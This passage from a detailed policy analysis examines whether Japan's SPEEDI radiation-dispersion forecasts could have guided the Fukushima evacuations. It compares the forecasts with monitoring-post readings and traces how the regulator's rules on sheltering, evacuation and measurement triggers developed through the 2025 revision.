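Haruki Madarame, the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, had dismissed the maps as a mere weather report. People who hold the inquiry's view can accept that description, because Namie's officials had assumed that winter winds would blow south and needed a weather report to correct them. An ordinary weather report might not have been enough, since most Japanese plants stand on coasts with mountains behind them. Yamazawa (2025), in *原発事故の大気拡散評価*, a lecture on dispersion modelling after nuclear accidents, argues that neither a few ground stations nor a meteorologist's judgement can establish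 where a plume goes over such terrain.

### Chino's check against the monitoring posts

This argument depends on the forecast direction being right. Chino tested it against readings from monitoring posts within 30 km of the plant. His agency's predecessor had developed SPEEDI, so he was judging his own institution's work. But the agencies had put the forecasts on their websites by May 2011, and Fukushima prefecture did not publish the readings until 21 September 2012. Nobody could have adjusted the forecasts to fit the readings, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

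The readings were no help on the day because most of the monitoring posts near the plant could not send them. In *より強靭な原子力災害対策に向けたアカデミアからの提案* (2023), a Science Council of Japan subcommittee reports that the tsunami struck five of the 23 posts within 10 km of the plant, and most of the others lost contact when backup power failed at the station that relayed their data. Chino therefore describes SPEEDI as the only source of timely information in the first days.

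The table sets seven of the readings beside the hourly unit-release forecasts, as Chino compares them.

| Monitoring post | Reading | Plume in the hourly forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kamihatori, 5.6 km northwest | 1,590 µSv/h at 15:00, 12 March | 1 to 2 hours late |
| Shinzan, 3.9 km north-northwest | 904 µSv/h at 17:00, 12 March | Almost on time |
| Ono, 4.9 km west-southwest | 390 µSv/h at 11:00, 15 March | About 2 hours late |
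| Yamada, 4.1 km west-northwest | 232 µSv/h at 13:00, 15 March | About 2 hours late |
| Namie, 8.6 km north-northwest | 32 µSv/h at 21:00, 15 March | Almost on time |
| Yamada again | 1,020 µSv/h at midnight, 15–16 March | 2 to 3 hours late |
| Ono again | 324 µSv/h between 11:00 and 12:00, 16 March | About 2 hours late |

On 15 March the real plume swung clockwise from the south through west to north-northwest, then back during the night. The forecast plume made the same turns in the same order. I think luck is unlikely to explain this match, because the wind changed abruptly several times.

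The lags are a more serious problem than they look because in every case the real plume arrived before the forecast one. If an official had told people to be indoors by the forecast hour, some of them would have been outside under the plume for up to three hours. A safety margin would solve this, but nobody could work out how large to make it while the monitoring posts were out of contact.

Chino also examined several of the special runs. NISA had received one by 13:42 on 12 March that showed where the planned venting of Unit 1 would send material. The containment pressure dropped at about 14:30, and the post at Kamihatori, in the direction the run had indicated, reached 1,590 µSv/h at 15:00. NISA therefore had 78 minutes' notice, but Kamihatori was inside the zone that the government had ordered people to leave that morning, so a warning could have helped only those still leaving.

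The forecast run after the hydrogen explosion gave some places much more notice than others. The building exploded at 15:36, and NISA had the result by 16:49. The run used a release time of 17:00, which Chino cannot explain. Dose rates rose towards Namie at 17:00, eleven minutes after the result arrived, which was too little time to warn the town. They rose towards Minamisoma, further north, between 19:00 and 20:00, so officials there could have had two hours or more to tell people to stay inside.

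The best example comes from 15 March. At about 06:00 workers heard a loud noise at the plant, and NISA asked for a forecast that assumed damage to Unit 2. The result arrived at 06:51. It showed iodine settling on the ground to the northwest in the 24 hours from 09:00, and the heavy contamination appeared there that evening.

The government's local headquarters already had a similar map. At 02:32 that morning it had received a 24-hour run, which it had ordered to plan its measurements. The run assumed a constant unit release and showed the plume south of the plant from dawn and northwest of it in the evening. Yamazawa compares this map with the reconstruction that the Nuclear Safety Commission published on 23 March and finds much the same pattern in both. According to Chino, the science ministry credited a SPEEDI forecast, in its investigation report, with getting a monitoring team quickly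 to the high-dose area in the northwest. If so, the forecast led to the 330 µSv/h reading.

SPEEDI failed on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when the air was almost still and material probably leaked out near the ground. On the morning of the 12th, SPEEDI predicted that the plume would go out to sea, but posts on several sides of the plant recorded up to 30 µSv/h. Yamazawa presents an analysis by a JAEA scientist, Haruyasu Nagai, that explains the error. The wind blew from the west-northwest at 5 to 7 metres per second at the height of the plant's stack, 120 metres up, but from the southeast at 1 to 2 metres per second at the ground. The two layers were separated by a temperature inversion, in which warm air lies over cooler air and stops the two from mixing. SPEEDI's grid was too coarse to reproduce the inversion, so the forecast missed the material drifting inland. By the afternoon the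 inversion had gone, both winds blew from the south-southeast, and the forecast matched the readings.

### What the forecasts would have changed, order by order

The inquiry compared each evacuation order with the forecasts for the hours that followed. The forecasts in the table come from the Government of Japan's final report, and the last column adapts the alternatives ICANPS suggests.

| Order | Forecast path of the plume | What following it would have changed |
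|---|---|---|
| 21:23, 11 March: leave within 3 km, stay indoors from 3 to 10 km | Out to sea until 05:00 | Nothing |
| 05:44, 12 March: leave within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, south from 13:00, west from 15:00, northwest to north from 16:00 to 18:00 | A reason to leave before noon, and care over the route afterwards |
| 18:25, 12 March: leave within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea from 20:00 until 10:00 | A wait of an hour or two for people heading north |
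| 11:00, 15 March: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | Southwest until noon, west to northwest from 13:00 to 02:00, then south to southeast | A deadline for leaving, or a night indoors first |

Authorities didn't need a forecast for the first evacuation order, since dose rates at the plant boundary began to rise only at about 04:00 the next morning, according to *Lessons Learned from the Initial Response to Nuclear Disaster* (Urabe, 2021).

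The ICANPS inquiry reasoned that people could have left in good order after the 05:44 evacuation order, even if the plant was leaking, because SPEEDI forecast that the plume would go out to sea. This was one of the forecasts that failed, as the plume near the ground was drifting inland. The mistake would have done little harm, since an hour outdoors at 30 µSv/h gives a dose of 0.03 millisieverts. With a larger leak at ground level, though, the same advice would have sent families out under the plume while officials assured them it was elsewhere.

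The evening order offered a small gain. A post in Minamisoma recorded about 20 µSv/h at around 21:00, so a family that drove north at once risked meeting the plume on the road, which it could have avoided by waiting until the plume had moved out to sea. The dose at stake was again a few hundredths of a millisievert, although nobody could have known that at the time.

The forecasts could have made a considerable difference on 15 March. By then officials also had direct evidence of a large release, because a reading near the plant's main gate had reached 11,930 µSv/h at 09:00, two hours before the order to stay indoors. Many people in the 20 to 30 km zone left despite the order. Namie's mayor had decided that morning to move everyone to Nihonmatsu. A forecast would have supported this decision and shown that people should leave before early afternoon or stay indoors until the next day. The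 people who, according to the inquiry, likely travelled with the plume left at around 15:00 or later.

ICANPS suggests that those who missed the deadline could have left after about 07:00 on 16 March, when the forecast plume was out to sea. The hourly forecasts showed the plume returning over land to the southwest and south between 12:00 and 14:00, but the post at Ono shows that it returned before noon. An official who allowed three hours for the lag would have had to stop departures on the roads south and southwest by 09:00. People heading northwest had longer, but they would have crossed ground that the plume had contaminated overnight. The 24-hour deposition map was more useful for them than the hourly maps of radioactivity in the air, which do not show contamination on the ground.

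An hour outdoors at 330 µSv/h, the reading in Namie on the evening of 15 March, adds about a third of a millisievert of external dose. The Nuclear Safety Commission estimated 28 millisieverts for someone who spent two weeks outdoors in the worst-affected districts. By these figures, a badly timed drive added far less external dose than a long stay in a heavily contaminated area. Officials could have shortened such stays without any forecast by acting on measurements they had from 15 March.

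Forecasts are more useful for protecting people from the iodine they inhale while a plume passes, because warnings based on measurements come too late to prevent it. The thyroid surveys at the end of March found no child above the screening level, but the teams did not go to Nihonmatsu, so their result is weak evidence about Namie's evacuees. I think good use of the forecasts would have spared some people a dose to the thyroid, though a modest one for most of them.

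### Hindsight and the unknown release

The inquiry made its comparison knowing how the wind had turned out. It also laid successive hourly maps end to end, which credits officials with more foresight than the maps gave them at the time. Chino writes that until 08:00 on 16 March, each map forecast only two hours ahead and covered a square 25 km across. If the plant was at the centre, the map ended about 12.5 km away, well short of Tsushima, and thousands of Namie's people there would have had to guess where the plume went next. At 05:44 on 12 March, an official had a forecast to about 07:00, not to noon. At 11:00 on 15 March, the latest map ended at 13:00, so it could not show that the plume would stay over land until the next morning.

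SPEEDI could forecast much further ahead on request, and the two early runs of 15 March covered a full day. Yamazawa recalls being dismayed that anyone would use the system by default to forecast only two or three hours at a time. He adds that the researchers who designed SPEEDI had hardly any say in how the government used it. The case for 15 March therefore holds despite the objection, because officials had day-long forecasts before the order. The case for 12 March is weaker because Chino dates the local headquarters' 24-hour runs only from the 14th.

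Chino may have picked favorable examples, since he discusses three of the 45 special runs that NISA ordered in five days. Almost any system looks good on its best three results out of 45. But he also followed the hourly forecasts through 15 and 16 March and reported the mornings on which they failed. The direction in a run depends on the wind and the height of release, not on the amount of radioactive material assumed, so runs for the same hours and height should have pointed the same way. Even so, a score for all 45 runs would be better evidence.

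The hardest objection concerns time. A map of where the air goes at 15:00 is of little use to someone who does not know whether the reactor will release anything at 15:00, and Fukushima released material in many episodes over days. The total at any place is a sum over those episodes:

D(x, t) = Σ qₖ · dₖ(x, t)

Here D is the dose rate at place x and time t, qₖ is the release rate in the k-th period, and dₖ is the dose rate that a unit release in that period would cause. For example, a town's dₖ might be zero in the morning, when the wind blows out to sea, and 2×10⁻¹⁵ µSv/h per Bq/h in the evening. A release of 10¹⁷ Bq/h then adds nothing to the town's dose rate if it happens in the morning, but 200 µSv/h if it happens in the evening. The wind forecast supplies every dₖ in advance, but nobody knew the release rate qₖ for any period.

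One answer is to assume that the plant leaks all the time. The forecaster then marks each hour in which a release would put the town under the plume, and officials keep people off the roads in those hours. This requires no knowledge of the reactor, but people also stay indoors when nothing is leaking, and a day of steady onshore wind leaves no safe hour. The 02:32 run on 15 March used this assumption, which happened to be close to the truth that day.

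Even a source term might not have made the dose figures usable. Slides published by NERIS (2012), a European network for nuclear emergency preparedness, compare a caesium map computed from modelled releases at Units 1 to 3 with the contamination measured by aircraft. The presenter took the difference as a sign of how difficult it is to recommend protective actions from computed doses. Chino partly agrees, pointing out that nobody has shown that SPEEDI would have produced reliable doses even with the reactor data system working. But the case for using the plume's forecast direction does not depend on dose forecasts.

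The US Seventh Fleet used forecasts in real time in March 2011. According to an appendix to the Science Council of Japan's opinion, by the dispersion modeller Hiroaki Kondo, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sent the fleet forecasts for up to two days ahead. These helped its ships avoid the plume, and measurements on board agreed reasonably well with the predictions. The aircraft carrier Ronald Reagan nevertheless spent twelve hours in the plume from noon on 13 March. Avoiding a plume is also easier for a ship at sea, which can turn away at any time, than for a town with only one mountain road.

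### What later models can do

Researchers have simulated the Fukushima accident many times since 2011. In the largest comparisons, which Yamazawa led between 2018 and 2020, first twelve models and then nine simulated the spread of caesium using identical inputs. According to the Science Council of Japan, every model got the plume's direction right to within about 22.5 degrees and its arrival time to within two or three hours. At 30 km, 22.5 degrees is an arc of about 12 km, half as wide as the uncertainty Yamazawa gives for SPEEDI's own runs. The best model differed from one episode to the next, and the average of eight or more models was more accurate than any single one.

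These tests measure how well the models simulate the movement of material through weather that researchers have already reconstructed. A forecast made during an accident also contains errors from the weather forecast, so it should be somewhat less accurate. Yamazawa says rain remains the largest problem. The three endorsements are also not fully independent, since the Science Council took its results from Yamazawa's project and lists him among the experts who helped with its opinion.

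He proposes giving up precision in exchange for reliability. Instead of a detailed hourly map, officials would get a yes or no on whether a plume could reach each 6 km square in each three-hour block. He tested this at six measuring points within 30 km of the plant, using nine models and a constant release. The Science Council of Japan reports that in 0.5% of cases or less, the models predicted no plume and one came anyway.

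That figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because Yamazawa's table gives each outcome as a share of total time, and most places have no plume most of the time. To judge the risk of a false all-clear, an official would want to know how many of the plumes that arrived the models missed.

When the release is known, forecasters can use the same approach to estimate a concentration with a range. Yamazawa suggests that for the plume that crossed the Tokyo area on 15 March 2011, they could have said, for example, that concentrations in western Tokyo between 09:00 and 12:00 would average about 10 Bq per cubic metre, with a 2.5% chance of around 100.

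JAEA has rebuilt SPEEDI's long-range version as a database, WSPEEDI-DB, which uses the sum above. JAEA's *Atmospheric Dispersion Database System* describes the steps. Every day the computer takes in new weather data, divides the coming days into short periods, and calculates separately how a release of 1 Bq/h in each period would spread. It does this for five substances, each representing a group that spreads in a similar way, and leaves out radioactive decay. When someone enters an actual or suspected release, the program multiplies each stored result by the release rate for its period, applies the decay and adds up the results.

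A one-day test case that used to take about seven minutes now takes three or four seconds, according to JAEA's *Quicker Calculation of Atmospheric Dispersion of Radioactive Materials under Various Conditions*. An official could therefore compare forecasts at once for a containment failure at 15:00, 18:00 or midnight. In March 2011, NISA had to order each such run separately. Stored forecasts also let staff estimate the release from measurements. *To effective use of atmospheric dispersion calculations in nuclear emergency response* (Terada, Tsuduki and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a tool for emergencies.

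Forecasts from the SPEEDI family of systems are already in use, though not for evacuation in Japan. According to a list from JAEA in Yamazawa's lecture of January 2025, JAEA was sending Ukraine's nuclear regulator a daily forecast for a hypothetical release from the Zaporizhzhia power station. Japan's own regulator, which rejects using forecasts to decide on evacuations, was running them to plan measurements after North Korean nuclear tests.

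WSPEEDI-DB shortens the calculation and makes it easy to compare many assumptions. It does not predict when a reactor will release material, and its speed does not correct errors in the wind forecast.

### The Science Council's proposals

The subcommittee addressed four proposals mainly to the regulator and the government:

- Plan protective actions with both measurements and forecasts, because the measuring network can fail in a disaster.
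- Revise the regulator's emergency guidelines so that there is one national rule for using forecasts, and make clear who is responsible. The present rule leaves the matter to local governments.
- Give scientists a standing role in advising the regulator. The Japanese text suggests a body like the committee in which volcanologists and officials jointly assess eruptions.
- Have the government, the regulator, local authorities, scientists and residents draw up protective measures together, and practise them in drills that use current data.

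The Science Council of Japan wants a public body to run the forecasts continuously, using weather data from the Japan Meteorological Agency. The agency's highest-resolution model has a 2 km grid and starts a new ten-hour forecast every hour. Because nobody will know the height of a release, forecasters would run the forecast for several heights. To estimate the most that rain could bring down on a place, they would add up all the radioactive material in the air above it.

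The subcommittee also concedes that the SPEEDI results Fukushima prefecture received in 2011 were almost entirely useless to the officials who got them. It asked who was supposed to do what with the results, where, when, how and why, and could find no answer to where, how or why. It even grants that the regulator may have had a point in fearing that such maps would do harm. Chino shows that the forecast direction was mostly right, but a prefectural official who opened the email on the night of 12 March would have found contours of meaningless doses and no advice.

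The subcommittee now proposes a narrower use for forecasts than the inquiry had in mind. Its plan concentrates on people who are already sheltering, mostly between 5 and 30 km from a plant. Some would have to move because a measured dose rate had passed a set value (500 µSv/h for departure within hours, 20 µSv/h for departure within days), others because they had been indoors for more than a week. Officials would plan those moves with the help of hourly forecast maps for the next 24 hours, which is the time the subcommittee assumes an evacuation journey needs. It also expects several hours, perhaps half a day, to pass between a forecast and the first bus, so the two-hour maps of March 2011 would have expired before anyone boarded.

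## The view that evacuation should rest on plant conditions and measurements

The commission appointed by Japan's parliament (NAIIC) published its findings in July 2012, the same month as the cabinet inquiry's final report, but had a much lower opinion of SPEEDI than the inquiry did. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) concludes that without release data from the reactor, SPEEDI's output was not accurate or reliable enough to draw evacuation zones. Some of the people involved knew of this limitation before the accident, but nobody revised the plan, and Japan had no monitoring network that could have replaced the forecasts.

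The two inquiries disagree less than they seem to. The cabinet's inquiry thought people could have used the maps to choose when to leave and which road to take. NAIIC considered whether officials could have used them to decide which towns to evacuate, which requires a dose estimate. It also thought the public overestimated what the government had withheld. Many people mistook the reconstruction published on 23 March for a forecast made during the releases.

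NAIIC was more troubled by the delay in evacuating Iitate, Tsushima and part of Kawamata. It argued that the government must have known by 23 March at the latest that doses were building up around these places, but designated them for evacuation only on 22 April. In NAIIC's view, if the government had set in advance a dose rate at which people must leave, it could have issued the order automatically instead of spending weeks on a new standard. The secretariat of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), Japan's nuclear regulator since September 2012, quoted this passage in slides it prepared in February 2017 to justify the NRA's present rules.

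After the reading of 330 µSv/h in Namie on the evening of 15 March 2011, those rules would have required officials to mark out the area within about a day and move its residents within about a week. Anyone still there would have left by 22 or 23 March, at least a month earlier than under the order of 22 April, and officials would not have needed a forecast.

### Why the regulator gave up forecasts

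The NRA's emergency guidelines, issued in October 2012, at first allowed officials to consult dispersion forecasts alongside measurements when deciding on evacuation. The NRA ended this in October 2014 with *緊急時迅速放射能影響予測ネットワークシステム(SPEEDI)の運用について* (2014), a decision on the operation of SPEEDI. It reasoned that nobody can know when a reactor will release radioactive material or how much, or remove the uncertainty from a weather forecast, so decisions based on SPEEDI could increase people's exposure. The NRA kept the system as possible reference material for other purposes, but planned to stop staffing it around the clock from the 2015 financial year.

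In April 2015, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority deleted forecasts from its emergency guidelines. Shiga prefecture's summary of the revision gives the reason that officials who run a forecast before deciding will be slower than officials who act on the state of the plant, whatever the method and however precise the forecast.

I think this is the regulator's best argument, because it would hold even if the wind forecast were perfect. Japan's pre-2011 plan required officials to wait for a calculation, and ministers evacuated people within 3 km of the plant by skipping that step.

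However, this argument applies only to the decision to start an evacuation. Once officials have ordered one, they can check a wind map while the buses are on their way without losing any time.

The NRA answered this point in a statement of 16 March 2016, five days after the cabinet had agreed that local governments could use forecasts on their own responsibility. It called the results unreliable whether the modeller assumes a unit release or estimates a source term in advance. It argued that telling people which way a plume will go would confuse the evacuation and increase the danger of exposure, and that evacuees cannot change their route and destination each time the forecast changes. It concluded that, before a release, people should evacuate from circular zones around the plant by a method fixed beforehand.

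The 2017 slides illustrate the danger with a sketch in which residents of a town in the predicted path move sideways to escape it, but the real release travels to their new location. The slides also show that from 05:00 to 15:00 on 12 March 2011, the forecasts pointed out to sea or south, but dose rates rose to the north and northwest and hardly changed to the south.

The comparison ends just as SPEEDI's forecast plume turns inland, an hour or two late, which makes the system look worse than it was. But the morning forecast was wrong, and a late forecast can also mislead people. A family that headed northwest at 15:00 because the map showed the plume to the south could have driven into radiation of 1,590 µSv/h. An hour there would have added about 1.6 millisieverts to their dose, and a larger release would have added more.

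### The rules that replaced forecasts

The NRA's system uses two kinds of trigger for protective actions. A plant-condition trigger (officially an emergency action level) applies when the reactor reaches a defined state, before anyone has measured a release. A measurement trigger (an operational intervention level) applies when a measured dose rate passes a set value. The table combines the NRA's slides with time limits from a flow chart published by Matsue, a city near the Shimane nuclear plant. The conditions in the first three rows are examples from longer lists.

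| Trigger | Within about 5 km of the plant | From 5 to 30 km |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake of intensity "lower 6" or more in the prefecture | Prepare to move people who need help | – |
| Plant loses all alternating-current power | People who need help leave, others prepare | Prepare to stay indoors |
| Emergency cooling water cannot reach the reactor | Everyone leaves and takes stable iodine | Everyone stays indoors |
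| 500 µSv/h measured | – | Officials identify the area within hours, and people leave |
| 20 µSv/h measured | – | Officials identify the area within a day, and people move out within a week |

The two measurement triggers also apply beyond 30 km. Hideki Kimura, who took part in the discussions on monitoring when the NRA drew up the guidelines, explains in *Sheltering or Evacuation?* (Yamazawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2016) that officials use a third, much lower trigger for food and drinking water, which they test wherever the dose rate exceeds 0.5 µSv/h.

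A person who stood outdoors for a week at a constant 20 µSv/h would receive about 3.4 millisieverts, so officials can take several days to move people. At 499 µSv/h, the same week would give 84 millisieverts, close to the NRA's planning benchmark of 100. Actual doses would be lower because short-lived substances decay and people spend most of the day indoors. But a district just below the upper trigger is hardly safer than one just above it, and officials would be unwise to take the full week there.

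### One accident under these rules

In a hypothetical accident, three towns lie in a line northwest of a plant, at 3, 12 and 25 km, and after the release a steady wind of 1.6 metres per second blows towards them.

| Time | Event | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Strong earthquake | Officials prepare to move frail residents of the nearest town |
| 01:00 | Plant loses all alternating-current power | Those residents leave; their neighbours pack |
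| 04:00 | Emergency cooling fails | The nearest town evacuates; the other two go indoors |
| 14:00 | Release begins | Monitoring teams start looking for contaminated areas |
| 14:31 | Plume reaches 3 km | The town has had more than ten hours to leave |
| 16:05 | Plume reaches 12 km; the monitor climbs to 700 µSv/h | Residents are already indoors |
| 18:20 | Plume reaches 25 km; the monitor peaks at 80 µSv/h | Residents are already indoors |
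| 20:00 | Officials confirm more than 500 µSv/h at 12 km | Residents of that town leave and take stable iodine |
| 18:00 next day | The monitor at 25 km still shows 40 µSv/h | Officials plan to move that town within the week |

The rules work well for the nearest town if there is this much warning before a release. In March 2011, the order to evacuate the area within 3 km of the plant came more than six hours before dose rates began to rise at the plant boundary. If the release in the example had begun at 05:00, many families would have been on the road under the plume.

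In the two outer towns, everyone is indoors long before the plume arrives, and a forecast would not have got them inside sooner. The NRA estimates that staying inside cuts the dose from inhaled material to about a quarter in a wooden house and a twentieth in an airtight concrete building. If a day outdoors would have given an inhaled dose of 40 millisieverts, a day indoors would give about 10 in the wooden house and 2 in the concrete building.

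The rules leave a gap in the middle town, where residents get their iodine four hours after the plume arrives because the guidelines tie its distribution to evacuation. An accurate forecast at 14:00 would give officials two hours to hand out the iodine before the plume arrives. They could also tell people when not to go out for food. Neither use would require anyone to evacuate in a direction taken from a map.

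Suppose instead that at 04:00 a forecast had shown the plume heading southeast, and officials had moved residents of a town on that side to the town at 25 km. The plume would have reached the evacuees there, perhaps while they were still queuing outside a gymnasium.

### What the IAEA and American rules allow

Japan's NRA took the widths of its two zones from the largest values in the IAEA's safety standards. It also set lower measured dose rates for ordering people to leave than the IAEA's defaults of 1,000 and 100 µSv/h.

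The IAEA also wants the first evacuation to be based on the state of the plant and to cover every direction. In its 2015 report on the Fukushima accident, it observed that Japan's earlier plans had based urgent decisions on doses calculated during the emergency instead of on plant conditions defined in advance. But its guidance on dose projections is less strict than the NRA's position. The IAEA warns that computer models may not predict a release, the plume's movement and the resulting doses quickly or accurately enough to be the sole basis for the first urgent actions. A government can follow that advice and still use a forecast as one input among several, which the NRA's 2014 decision rules out for evacuation.

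American practice also starts from plant conditions. After declaring a general emergency, a plant's operator has 15 minutes to recommend protective actions to state and local authorities, and cannot wait for a dose calculation. The operator usually recommends evacuating everyone within 2 miles (3.2 km) and people up to 5 miles (8 km) downwind. Officials then extend the area if projections or field measurements show that doses farther out could reach the federal guideline of 1 to 5 rem. Because that guideline is a projected dose, officials cannot apply it before a release without a calculation.

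American planners therefore accept the speed argument but reject the NRA's conclusion about direction. They take some risk that the wind will turn so that they can move fewer people. Terrain and roads differ between the two countries, so the comparison does not settle which is right, but it shows that a government can act immediately on plant conditions and still take the wind into account.

### Deaths caused by evacuation

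The NRA prefers sheltering largely because of the deaths that followed the 2011 evacuations. Hospitals and nursing homes within 20 km of the plant struggled to find vehicles and places to go. NAIIC reports that 60 patients died in March from complications related to the evacuation. The government had ordered 146,520 people out of their homes, and many had to move more than once.

At a press conference on 22 March 2016, the NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, pointed out that radiation had caused no deterministic effects (harm such as radiation sickness that appears above a threshold dose) among the public, but that evacuation had killed people. He cited an early figure of about 500 deaths from Fukushima prefecture and a more recent estimate of about 1,500 that included indirect deaths.

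The prefecture's official count of disaster-related deaths has since passed 2,300. It covers people who died of illness, exhaustion or suicide after the disaster, including people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. The count is therefore an upper limit on deaths from the nuclear evacuation, some of which resulted from years of displacement rather than the journey.

Radiation protection specialists commonly assume that each sievert adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. On that assumption, the 28 millisieverts that the Nuclear Safety Commission estimated for the worst-affected districts would add about 0.14 percentage points. Because the cancer would usually take years to appear, a bedridden patient of 85 has little to gain from avoiding that dose, and can die during a long evacuation by bus.

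A forecast that wrongly puts a hospital under the plume can prompt an evacuation that kills patients, even if no radiation reaches them. This is why the NRA wants frail people to shelter in concrete buildings if moving them would be dangerous, even within 5 km of a plant.

But no forecast guided the evacuation in which the 60 patients died. The government had ordered people out of circular zones around the plant based on plant conditions, as the NRA now wants officials to do. The deaths are strong evidence for moving fewer people and preparing hospitals better. They are evidence against using forecasts only if forecasts would lead officials to move more people, and the American scheme uses wind direction to move fewer.

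### When measurements come late or not at all

The Meteorological Society of Japan objected to the 2014 decision. Its president, Toshiki Iwasaki, wrote in the report by Yamazawa and colleagues that measurements describe present conditions and give no advance warning. Monitors near the ground can also miss material passing overhead, which rain may then bring down. Two campaign groups, Mihama-no-Kai and Green Action (2015), complained that an evacuation based on measurements begins only after people have been exposed.

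The NRA partly concedes this. According to Shiga prefecture's summary, it decided against planning to distribute iodine beyond 30 km because an order given once monitors detect the plume might come too late to work well. It relies on sheltering and food restrictions there instead. Within 30 km, plant conditions provide the advance warning that measurements cannot, so people are supposed to be indoors before the release. The objection is stronger for places such as Iitate, most of which lies more than 30 km from the Fukushima plant. To extend the sheltering order there in time, officials would need some idea of where the plume was going.

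Iwasaki proposed using unit-release forecasts as maps of relative danger and drawing the danger areas generously. He accepted that this would produce false alarms, and thought it more important never to miss a warning. Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on what people have to do in response. Keeping a village indoors for an afternoon does little harm, but one of Iwasaki's sample warnings requires people to evacuate, and the deaths of 2011 show how harmful evacuation can be. He also overstated the method's reliability when he wrote that a unit-release forecast would never fail to give an alarm, since SPEEDI missed the drift inland on the morning of 12 March.

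Basing evacuation on measurements also requires equipment and staff that the same earthquake may have put out of action. In 2011 nearly all the monitoring posts around the Fukushima plant lost contact with the prefecture. Yoshihiro Koyama, who coordinated the prefecture's nuclear response, writes in the same report that most of the posts kept measuring until their generators ran out of fuel around 15 March, but nobody knew this until staff collected the data later.

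The prefecture had planned for a monitoring team of 120 but had about 30 people at work by 14 March. The team had trouble finding fuel and replacements, and their radios barely reached the monitoring cars. That evening they abandoned the centre, about 5 km from the plant, and moved to Fukushima city. The heaviest contamination fell the next day. Under today's rules, officials would have needed a reading of 20 or 500 µSv/h to order anyone to leave, at a time when they were without most of their monitors.

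One reason the NRA gave for dropping forecasts from the guidelines was that SPEEDI had not functioned in 2011. In *SPEEDIを使わない? 30km以遠は屋内退避だけ?* (2015), an appeal for public comments, the environmental group FoE Japan replied that the failure lay in how officials had operated the system. The NRA can defend the monitoring posts in the same way, since most of them kept working and only the link failed. It has not explained why a broken link should disqualify SPEEDI but not the posts.

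### The Noto earthquake and the revision of 2025

On 1 January 2024 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto peninsula, where the Shika nuclear plant stands. The plant had been shut down since 2011 and released no radioactive material, but the earthquake caused problems that would have complicated an evacuation. Landslides and cracks closed roads and cut off villages, and many wooden houses collapsed. Some people took refuge in damaged homes and plastic greenhouses, which cannot keep contaminated air out. Up to 18 of the 116 monitoring posts around the plant stopped sending data.

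The earthquake therefore disrupted evacuation, sheltering and measurement at the same time. Although a forecast could not have repaired roads or roofs, it could have estimated radiation levels where monitors were not reporting and shown which cut-off villages needed help most urgently.

In March 2024, after hearing concerns from local officials near another plant, Onagawa, the NRA set up a team to study when sheltering should end, how long it can last, when to switch to evacuation, and whether people may go out. The contents list of the team's report of 28 March 2025 places the response to combined disasters among the premises the NRA had already settled.

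The NRA wrote the results into its guidelines on 10 September 2025. Under the older wording, which the Cabinet Office reproduced in its material on the Shimane plant, residents between 5 and 30 km from a plant had to stay indoors until officials evacuated them in stages or measurements reached a trigger level. The new text makes sheltering the main protective action in that zone. Officials decide after about three days whether sheltering can continue, then review the decision daily. They switch to evacuation if supplies run short, or if so much outside air enters houses during a long or repeated release that they no longer protect people.

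The NRA received 103 public comments on the draft, many accusing it of abandoning residents to radiation. In its published replies, the NRA wrote that it aims to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, not at zero, while limiting the harm that protective actions cause. Evacuation remains possible beyond 5 km, either as a precaution if the plant deteriorates or after measurements. Authorities would reconsider sheltering on the third day, but it would not automatically end then. Short trips outside are meant mainly for the period before a release.

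Several commenters argued that houses protect people less than the NRA suggests. They cited figures from the NRA's own study team showing that sheltering reduces the dose by only 25% in a wooden house and 50% in a concrete one. These need not conflict with the NRA's figures, which are a reduction to a quarter in a wooden house and a twentieth in a concrete one, because the NRA's figures cover only inhaled material and people indoors also receive radiation from outside. But a resident who hears only that a wooden house cuts the dose to a quarter will overestimate its protection.

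One commenter asked whether all the monitoring posts would work when officials needed them. The NRA answered that it would keep strengthening the monitoring system and use different means of communication. Officials can also send out portable monitors, cars and aircraft. These make a complete loss of data less likely, but the NRA's reply included no rule for a district with no readings.

A commenter quoted guidance on collapsed houses from a question-and-answer document that the NRA's secretariat issued in April 2025. Under this guidance, people who cannot shelter at home or in a nearby public building are to leave the 30 km zone by car or bus, with help from the armed forces or fire service if necessary. In Noto, some of these people would have had no passable road.

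Another reply weakens the NRA's general case. In it, the NRA admitted that officials can hardly measure and compare the physical and mental harm of sheltering with that of evacuation, and said they would weigh such factors together with local governments. NAIIC had described how residents between 20 and 30 km from the Fukushima plant suffered when an order to stay indoors lasted for weeks and they ran short of necessities. Sheltering is clearly safer for a few hours while a plume passes, but nobody can be sure that it still is after several days without power or deliveries.

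The rule in force in late 2026 comes from the revised guidelines, which took effect on 3 October 2025. People within about 5 km leave when the plant reaches a general emergency, and people from 5 to 30 km stay indoors. Officials order further evacuation if the plant's condition requires it, or when measurements pass 500 or 20 µSv/h. They do not use dispersion forecasts for any of these decisions.

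On 18 February 2026 the NRA adopted a separate document explaining in detail how sheltering should work, along with a new set of questions and answers, according to its report for the year to the end of February 2026. A week later it was still reviewing its plant-condition triggers and working out what state a damaged reactor must reach before officials can tell people to leave shelter.

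## The view that nobody was responsible for acting, and who should be

A third explanation is that officials left SPEEDI's forecasts unused because no office had the duty to turn them into an order. The Nuclear Safety Technology Center had to produce a map every hour, and the prime minister could order an evacuation, but nobody in between had to work out what a map meant for a particular town and tell someone who could act on it. This explanation puts less weight on the quality of the forecasts than SPEEDI's defenders and opponents do, both of whom judge the system by it.

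Shin-etsu Sugawara of Kansai University and Kohta Juraku of Tokyo Denki University developed this explanation from documents and interviews with people who had dealt with the system. Several findings of the cabinet's inquiry also support it, although the inquiry's members thought the forecasts were good enough to use.

### How SPEEDI became "basic information"

Japan decided to develop SPEEDI after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States. A national research institute built the first version between 1980 and 1985, and the system has since cost more than 10 billion yen to develop, according to Juraku's 2023 lecture on faith in technical solutions, *技術主義のステレオタイプをどう乗りこえるか*. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) first mentioned SPEEDI in its emergency guidelines in 1992. A 1999 accident at a nuclear fuel factory in Tokaimura led to a new emergency law, and the government's Nuclear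 Emergency Response Manual of 2000 gave SPEEDI a formal role.

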